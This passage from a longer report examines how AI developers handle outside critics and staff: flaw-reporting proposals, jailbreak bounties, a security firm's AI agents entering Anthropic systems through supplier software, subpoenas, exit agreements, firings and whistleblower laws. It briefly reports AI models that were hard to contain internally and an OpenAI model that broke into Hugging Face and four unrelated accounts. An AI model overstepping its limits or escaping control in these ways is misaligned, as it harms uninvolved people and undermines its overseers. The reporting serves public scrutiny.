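These terms often had another purpose. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* cites clauses that prohibit "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection". A developer has good reason to stop a rival from collecting millions of answers to copy its model. But a researcher measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice also needs to collect thousands of answers automatically, and would break the same clause.

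*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) expanded the earlier call into three proposals. Its 34 authors, who include lawyers, security experts and AI researchers, borrow heavily from coordinated disclosure in software. Some of them work for Google and Microsoft, but their authorship does not commit either company to the proposals.

Their first proposal is a standard form for reporting flaws, along with rules for what researchers may do. The form records which system the researcher tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, and which of the developer's policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, it should also record how often the bad answer appears.

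The frequency of a failure matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a prompt produces instructions for making a poison in 2% of attempts. An engineer who tries it 20 times has about a 67% chance of never seeing the problem (0.98 to the 20th power), and may close the researcher's report as impossible to reproduce. If the researcher reports getting the instructions 20 times in 1,000 attempts, the engineer knows that 20 tries are too few. In a popular chatbot, a 2% failure rate could still affect many people.

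Under the second proposal, each developer would run a disclosure programme with legal protection for researchers. Researchers could report flaws anonymously and track what happens to their reports, which is difficult at the many companies that, according to Longpre and Appel, accept reports only by email. The developer would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken the rules of engagement. The programme would also accept a wider range of flaws. Developers that offered bounties often paid only for security problems, such as a way to read other customers' data, and not for reports that a model encouraged users to harm themselves.

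The third is a shared centre that passes reports on to everyone affected. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards will often defeat others' too. A researcher who reports it to only one developer may leave the rest exposed, and may not know who they are, because many companies build other firms' models into their products without saying so. The centre would privately alert the affected companies and publish after a delay. It would face the same problem as the PHP team, since telling more companies about a flaw makes a leak more likely.

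### Bounties for AI models

Developers have taken up the second proposal unevenly, and some started before the paper appeared. OpenAI launched a bug bounty in April 2023 but excluded problems with the content of its models' output. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on many different questions. It opened a new safeguard to public attack for a week in February 2025, and 339 people took part. It paid a total of $55,000 to the four who beat every level.

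That is very little money for a large AI company. Anthropic learned that its safeguard could fail before the company had to depend on it, and nobody had to break its terms of service to show this. Bounties also suit a developer better than some other kinds of criticism, because a jailbreak is a specific fault that engineers can try to repair, and it costs the company much less than a finding that it should delay a model or stop training it.

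A bounty can also restrict what participants say. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for the biological safeguards on its model GPT-5, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. The case for secrecy is strong, because a working jailbreak might help someone make a weapon. But an agreement that covers every finding also prevents participants from telling the public that the safeguard failed, even without explaining how. When Google introduced a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the products.

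These programmes fall short of the general safe harbor researchers asked for. A bounty protects people who test what the company has chosen, under the company's rules, so it gives no assurance to a sociologist who wants to check whether a chatbot treats poor and rich users differently.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, a public argument began over the rules of a bounty. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to the government and to businesses.

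Anthropic and Cathedral agree on the basic facts. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Washington Post*, Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty. It got into Anthropic's systems through commercial software that Anthropic buys from other firms. Its researchers reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered limited parts of its systems. It closed the route and informed federal officials.

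Cathedral's draft report presented the episode as a warning to American companies. It argued that if weaknesses in ordinary office software are enough to get into one of the most advanced AI developers, defences have fallen badly behind what attackers can now do.

Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. By its account, the researchers had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before they turned to the outside products. They saw some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with its AI, the models' code or their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic's monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty's rules and of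 not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems. Cathedral answered that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research.

The two timings are compatible if Cathedral's 12 hours began when its agents turned to the outside software. The accusation about rules is harder to assess without a record of what the agents did. Both companies have reason to describe those actions selectively, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and benefits if the story is alarming, while Anthropic benefits if it seems unremarkable.

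Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Washington Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网, he thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that every company struggles with the risk from outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed it better. His view supports Cathedral's claim about the flaw but doesn't settle how Cathedral behaved.

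Anthropic does not seem to have shut out an informed critic here, since it had invited attacks and acted on the finding. A company that runs a bounty also needs to be able to object when someone goes too far, because some of the data on its systems belongs to employees and customers who never agreed to a test. The episode may still make other researchers more cautious. If they can't tell in advance whether a supplier's software counts as part of the target, they may test only Anthropic's own systems, although real attackers won't limit themselves to those.

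### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's dispute with several small non-profits in 2025 involved subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. A party to a lawsuit can send them to people outside the case. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Some advocacy groups had also criticised the plan.

In early August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of one such group, Encode. One was addressed to the organisation and the other to Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Calvin made the matter public that October and accused the company of intimidation. He described the episode as the most stressful period of his professional life (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #15*). Encode had three full-time employees and had supported SB 53, a California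 bill on AI safety.

Tyler Johnston, who founded another group, the Midas Project, said he had received a nearly identical demand. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists and others.

OpenAI said it acted because the groups might be working with its opponents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to preserve evidence and find out about conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He called delivery by a sheriff standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards.

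Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, likewise says in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. Calvin replied that OpenAI had "a hard time believing" that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue.

A company in a lawsuit is entitled to ask whether its opponent is paying for a campaign against it. If Musk had secretly funded these groups, the public would have had an interest in knowing. But the company could investigate funding by requesting financial records and correspondence with Musk or his companies. Demanding a group's communications with journalists goes well beyond that and could discourage people from speaking to the group.

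The burden was also very unequal. If one of Encode's three employees had spent a month on the subpoenas, the group would have lost a third of that month's capacity. OpenAI would barely notice the cost of a lawyer's time on the same task. A subpoena can therefore deter a small critic even when the company has a legitimate reason to send it, so the deterrent effect does not prove that the company meant to deter criticism.

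These groups only loosely fit the definition of an informed critic. They were not testing models or reporting flaws that OpenAI had missed, and whether the company should change its structure is partly a question of values. The subpoenas matter to researchers mainly as an example of what might happen to them if they publicly criticize a wealthy developer.

### What outsiders can count

The Belfer Center has done the broadest count so far of what happens after a report. It found that developers had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to only 14% of significant findings. They may have fixed others without saying so publicly, but outsiders can't tell how many.

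The inside visits don't fill this gap. METR says that Anthropic patched some of the flaws found in the three-week exercise, but doesn't say how many. OpenAI says it fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified this. A second visit could confirm such repairs. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on another assessment of the monitoring system.

Bans on researchers are harder to count than repairs. The 2024 call for a safe harbor relied on informal evidence, which can't show how often researchers are banned. A developer could publish how many accounts it suspends for misuse, but it may not know how many belonged to researchers. If 50 of 100,000 suspended accounts belonged to researchers, a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 61% chance of finding none of them. Asking suspended users to say in their appeals whether they are researchers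 would find more of them, though some of the people claiming to be researchers would be criminals.

The subpoenas are easier to trace because the recipients spoke up. The groups known to have faced legal demands include Encode, the Midas Project and CANI, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The Decoder mentions several others. Such a public list leaves out anyone who received a private warning and kept quiet.

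## What happens to AI company staff who raise safety concerns?

Outside testers can study an unreleased model only on the developer's terms, but the developer's staff work with it every day. They may see a safeguard fail months before any outside evaluator gets access. Staff need this knowledge to build the model, so a developer that wants to stop them sharing it has to rely mainly on contracts and the threat of dismissal.

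### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that restricted for life what they could say about the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. Signers promised not to disparage OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement. They also had to keep its terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

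Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, announced his resignation in April 2024 and refused to sign away his right to criticise the company. The equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by AIWI, a Berlin organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI only if he did not reveal its secrets.

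OpenAI's secrecy clause, which hid the agreement itself, probably misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did. Suppose 500 people have left a company, and 75 of them would voice a serious criticism of it if they could. Outsiders who hear from none of those 75 will reasonably conclude that hardly anyone has a complaint, unless they know that all 500 signed a promise of silence.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known the agreements threatened people's equity. Vox then reported evidence that he and other senior leaders had approved those provisions. In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI wrote that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. If that is accurate, the company never carried out its threat, but it had little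 need to because almost everyone seems to have signed.

OpenAI also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise in return. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The number released was probably much higher. One former employee wrote in a comment that the clause against mentioning the agreement still seemed to be in force after the release email, so they asked OpenAI's human resources staff for permission before telling anyone. Some of the emails said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while others released people from particular clauses and left the rest in place.

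The post suggested that former staff who were free to speak should say so, because each statement would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website saying that it has never received a secret government demand for data. The company takes the notice down if it receives such a demand.

It is hard to say how much criticism the agreements prevented. A former employee who signed one and then went to work at METR commented that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. They thought other pressures mattered more. Confidentiality agreements already cover most of what an insider learns, and a developer can become less willing to work with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends. Many researchers would also rather be neutral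 experts than campaigners. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, argued that the post had read one of the clauses too broadly. Kokotajlo evidently took the agreement more seriously, since he risked most of what his family owned to avoid it.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke a federal law against stopping people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. AIWI says nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. Even a ruling against OpenAI would have helped only some critics, because the SEC's job is to protect investors, and a company can build a dangerous model without misleading its shareholders.

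Five senators also sent Altman a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, noting that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asking whether it followed the same practices itself. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote separately to ask about the company's protections for whistleblowers, so that they could judge whether the federal government needed to intervene.

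### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI developers to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and support open criticism. They also asked developers to promise not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

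A developer can grant the first three requests without giving up much. The last would let employees decide when the internal process had failed and which secrets the public needed to know, and developers worry about losing trade secrets. But without some promise of this kind, a company can reject a warning and then use its confidentiality agreement to keep the warning from everyone else.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company who gave a name. AIWI reports that Nanda still works there and leads a team, and that two other signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Signing did not end these three people's careers in AI, but they were in demand, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened to someone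 with fewer job offers.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous phone line it had opened for staff that spring. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders would find it very hard to tell how seriously the company took its commitments.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. When people began discussing them publicly in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such terms could disclose that, and that Anthropic would not enforce them. Severance is usually extra money offered to departing employees, so someone who turned it down would give up less than someone who lost equity they had already earned. Otherwise the two companies had a similar problem, and Anthropic started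 to correct it about two weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's terms.

### What developers now promise their staff

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy lets employees report problems internally, including through an anonymous line, confirms their right to go to government agencies such as the SEC, and promises no retaliation. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed. This second promise rules out the kind of secrecy that had made OpenAI's former staff look content.

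The two documents cover different concerns. A channel for reporting breaches of a safety policy suits an employee who thinks the company has skipped a required test. It is less suited to someone who thinks the company ran every test but the tests are inadequate, a common worry in a field that is still working out how to test its products.

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy and found weaknesses that matter most in a serious dispute. The promise against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding, so an employee might not be able to sue if OpenAI breaks it. It's unclear how separate the people who handle complaints are from the legal department, human resources and senior executives, any of whom might be the subject of a complaint. If the company's lawyers run an investigation, OpenAI might later claim that the results are privileged and withhold them from an employee who sues.

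The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on their safety practices. AIWI reports that, as of the January 2026 edition, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had shared details of its own and promised to publish it. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for making clear that its secrecy agreements don't restrict reports about safety, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all scored 0 because they had not publicly disclosed any such protection.

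These scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than how they actually treat critics. But an employee deciding whether to speak up has little else to go on, and the companies that scored 0 had given their employees nothing in writing.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook (now Meta), signed a non-disparagement agreement and later drew wide attention for criticizing the company. In 2025 Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging Meta, and accused the company of trying to silence her. Meta says she signed voluntarily and has to abide by the agreement. Her criticism was not about AI safety, but an AI researcher who had signed similar terms could face the same demand.

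The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that when AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblower policies, one company, which the article does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, although Anthropic publicly endorsed California's SB 53, which contains such protections, in September 2025.

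### Dismissals and disputed reasons

In February 2026, CNN (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce pornographic content. According to KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Her opposition and her firing could be unrelated. Outsiders have not seen the evidence behind the accusation.

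On 9 June 2026, the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in California for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) sets out his allegations. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and was promoted to a leading position within months. He says that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, expected proper safety testing, but that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted for the chatbot Grok. By Kim's account, Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that he had also complained about discriminatory bias in Grok.

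These are one side's claims, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about them. If Kim is right about the timing, it would interest a court, though a manager who had already decided to dismiss someone might also want to do it before an important meeting. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, shortly before he sued. A lawsuit has an advantage over an argument in the press because each side can demand the other's documents.

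OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni led to a more public argument. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October, saying OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each side said over the following days.

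On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. They denied leaking details of new, harder-to-monitor model designs to The Information, or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. They wrote that he kept his managers informed, had the support of OpenAI executives and board members, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says she opened a sensitive email by mistake while she still had access to an executive's account, and told the executive within minutes.

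OpenAI called the three researchers' conduct "a significant breach of trust". A spokesperson said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers for their contributions to safety and wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. The company said it agreed with the researchers' requests, including outside assessors working within OpenAI and models whose reasoning people can monitor. It did not directly answer questions about which policies they had broken.

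Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three safety researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). By 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no sign that any outside review had tested either side's account.

The three researchers' social media posts are weaker evidence than they seem that OpenAI fired them for their views. In September, all three had posted calls for AI companies to slow down or drawn attention to safety concerns. But if half of OpenAI's safety staff had posted something similar that month, there would be about a one in eight chance that any three picked at random had all done so. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said in September that AI development needed to slow down. It would be odd for the company to fire people for a view he had just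 expressed, although his statement committed OpenAI to much less than some of its researchers wanted.

The rules seem to have been unclear, which is the strongest point in the researchers' favour. They describe the Hugging Face incident as unprecedented and say policies "were being developed in real time". Korbak says he thought his close contact with outside evaluators was within OpenAI's rules and norms. When a rule is vague, many people may break it, and managers can then choose whom to punish. If 40 employees had shared similar material with outsiders and OpenAI had fired only these three, the violation would be real but wouldn't explain why the company had picked them. If nobody else had shared anything comparable, OpenAI's account would be much more credible.

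OpenAI could let an independent investigator whom both sides trust see the evidence and make that comparison, without publishing anything confidential. It could do this even if it has legal reasons to say little in public about former employees, and even if a detailed public accusation might harm them further. Meanwhile, the three warn that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak.

The difficulty in both the California dispute and those at OpenAI is that safety staff often have to handle sensitive information, talk to outsiders and argue with managers, so a company can nearly always object to something they did. In an earlier case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that the company gave him an official warning for sending the board a memo about the risk of espionage, and later questioned him about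 his loyalty. OpenAI said it fired him over a leak, not the memo.

### Leaving in order to speak

Jacob Coxon spoke out after resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The resignation letter he posted drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) quote him in *‘Gambling with our lives’* as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all".

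Senior staff confirmed much of what Coxon said, and a company can't dismiss them as ill-informed as easily as it can a junior critic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He said this while working there, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerated public criticism at the time, although a senior researcher whom rivals would gladly hire risks less than most employees.

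On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that he described companies run on the principle of moving fast and fixing things later, and that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, were also due to appear. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), council speaker Julie Menin invited other current and former staff to come forward, confidentially if they preferred.

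News outlets and Menin called Coxon a whistleblower, but his case differs from the dismissals. He gave an expert's forecast and a general description of how the companies work, not evidence of a particular failure that a regulator could check. News coverage does not report that Anthropic punished him for resigning or testifying. Under the terms OpenAI used two years earlier, a departing employee who wrote such a letter might have lost millions of dollars. Ending those terms may therefore have made it easier for people like Coxon to speak out, though Kokotajlo did so while they were still in use.

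Coxon's departure got results that few internal complaints could. Within days Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all said that AI development should slow down, and The News International reports that three senators with very different views on AI backed the same bill. But an employee who can be heard only by resigning can do so only once. Anthropic lost a researcher who knew its work, and Coxon can no longer see what the company does next.

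### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. The signatories of the right-to-warn letter complained that these protections leave out many of the risks they worry about, because no law yet deals with those risks. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a company whose own tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks once someone gets round its refusals. The company is under pressure to compete, so it adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to defeat, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. It then fires an employee for reporting the results in confidence to a government agency.

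Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee would have had any legal remedy when they wrote. The main protection for staff at the leading AI companies was California's general whistleblower law, which covers only reports of lawbreaking. A prosecutor might be able to win a conviction after a disaster, but the employee has to decide whether to report beforehand, when nobody can be sure that the company has done anything illegal.

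Former OpenAI employees have alleged that the company deployed GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures. If they are right, a conscientious employee ought to report something like this, but breaking an internal procedure was not in itself illegal.

The same limit may explain the wording of Kim's lawsuit. He says he told xAI that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. A safety researcher would more naturally say that a model might help somebody build a weapon, but a lawyer using a statute about lawbreaking has to connect that danger to an offence by the company.

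In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Employees don't have to be right about the danger or show that the company broke any other law.

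SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the act. Because large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, a company that ignored its own published procedures could now be breaking the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, update them monthly on the report's status, and pass the reports to directors and officers every quarter. Boeing's chief project engineer said he did not learn of an alarming simulator result for years. A rule like this would make such a delay less likely, as long as somebody filed a report.

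The law also makes it easier for employees to win a case. Once an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If a judge thought there was a 60% chance that it would have done so, the company would win under the ordinary civil standard, which requires more than 50%, but would probably lose under the higher one. California's older whistleblower law has a similar rule, which could help Kim. AIWI lists the burden of proof among the main strengths of SB 53, along with employees' ability to ask a court for an order against retaliation before the case is over.

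The main weakness of the new protections is that they cover only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while training models might not qualify, nor might someone like Coxon, who worked on pre-training. They would have to rely on the older law and show that they were reporting a violation.

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, with effect from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Reports must still concern a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Ignoring such a risk can therefore be a breach in itself, which closes much of the gap. A voluntary EU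 code of practice adds that a healthy company would, for example, tell its workers about its whistleblowing policy every year.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that might let a foreign country steal a model. Contracts could not remove these rights, and a company could not force employees into private arbitration, where the evidence would probably stay secret. An employee who won a case could receive double back pay. According to AIWI, the bill was still before Congress in 2026.

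| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and responsible colleagues who can investigate |
| EU AI Act, with protection since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the act | The employer, public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
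| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill | Current and former employees | A substantial and specific danger, a security weakness or lawbreaking | Government officials or the employer |

Only the European rules ever protect an employee who goes to the public. They do so if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. This protection will do little for most people who build the leading American models, because they work in California and it depends on the employment laws of EU countries.

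The two American texts are narrower. Neither lists independent evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, which affects the OpenAI dispute. If an OpenAI employee gave METR evidence of a danger without the company's authorisation, SB 53 would not protect that disclosure, however serious the danger. Korbak's defence therefore depends on OpenAI's own rules and instructions. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill would also exclude disclosures to journalists and watchdog groups, and probably reports about highly speculative future harms.

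Requiring concerns to be "specific" is a sensible filter, because a government agency can't investigate every engineer's bad feeling about the future. But it may exclude AI researchers' gravest fears, which are often about models that do not exist yet. Coxon, who told the council that humanity would probably lose control of AI, might well have failed to qualify, because the danger he described comes from an entire industry rather than an identifiable model or decision.

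Neither SB 53 nor a ban on retaliation pays anyone to come forward. New York's council is considering whether to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. The SEC already does something similar for securities fraud, and Bullock and Arnold report that it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The average award, about $5 million, is more than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk, but such awards are possible only when a company has broken a law and been fined for it.

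### What staff believe about unreleased models

At the New York hearing, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI refused to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, saying 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. She said developers should not train a model without an extremely strong case that they could keep it under human control. Her standard applies before training, when almost nobody outside the company can check whether the company has met it.

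On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies permanently. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

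"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But the people who could correct that impression also work at the companies, and the few outside evaluators who see internal models often can't publish what they find. California's SB 53 now protects safety researchers at either company from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to think a model poses a catastrophic risk and report it to the state's attorney general, but it doesn't protect employees who take the same concern to Axios.

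## How far does the comparison with AI developers hold?

A bookmaker loses money to a skilled customer on every winning bet, so it can't get that customer's information without paying for it. An AI developer doesn't have this reason to turn away informed critics. A tester who shows that a model will help someone build a weapon costs the developer at most a fee. The developer loses more if the finding becomes public, or if it responds by delaying a release or adding a safeguard that annoys customers. It can therefore listen to almost anybody at little expense, as long as it doesn't act on what it learns and the finding stays private.

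Adverse selection explains much about bookmakers but little about AI developers. One would therefore expect developers to refuse fewer critics outright and to ignore more of what critics tell them. The Belfer Center's count of documented responses is consistent with this but can't prove it.

### Who bears the loss

When a bookmaker's odds are out of date, the bookmaker bears most of the loss, but a flaw in an AI model can hurt people who never agreed to any risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face also got into four accounts on other online services, whose owners had no part in the test.

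Developers do bear some of the consequences of their errors. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, which it said would slow its research. A company whose model caused a disaster could face ruinous lawsuits, but it can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, it would bear at most a tenth of that harm. In the earlier example, the firm had to bear more than 40% before a repair was worth making.

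In July 2024 the AI developer Anthropic conceded that the private sector lacked "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks effectively (Anthropic, 2024). It was writing to a California legislator about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. A month later, it told the governor that catastrophic risks were "the least likely to be addressed well by the market on its own" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic may have hoped for rules that would bind less careful rivals, but companies rarely volunteer that their own incentives are inadequate.

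California's penalties for retaliation are too small to change those incentives much. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the law's threshold for a large developer, takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the developer far more than the fine.

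Bookmakers that shut out winning bettors seem to lose only a little accuracy. Shutting out critics is more worrying in AI, even if the loss of accuracy is just as small, because strangers bear the harm from the errors. The comparison with bookmakers is therefore weak on this point, and Boeing is a closer match, since passengers bore most of the harm from MCAS.

### Finding the error another way

A bookmaker that refuses skilled customers can copy the odds of a rival that accepts them. Similarly, an AI developer that ignored independent researchers could still learn from what they found in its rivals' released models. Anyone can test those models, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

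The public cannot test a model that stays inside the company. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident, for example, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Bullock and Arnold argue that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks.

The best counterexample comes from the same incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems before OpenAI got in touch, so an outsider did discover what an unreleased model could do, but only by being attacked. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later praised OpenAI's help and added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Delangue has a business reason to say this, since Hugging Face depends on openness, but he had also just seen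 the harm secrecy could do.

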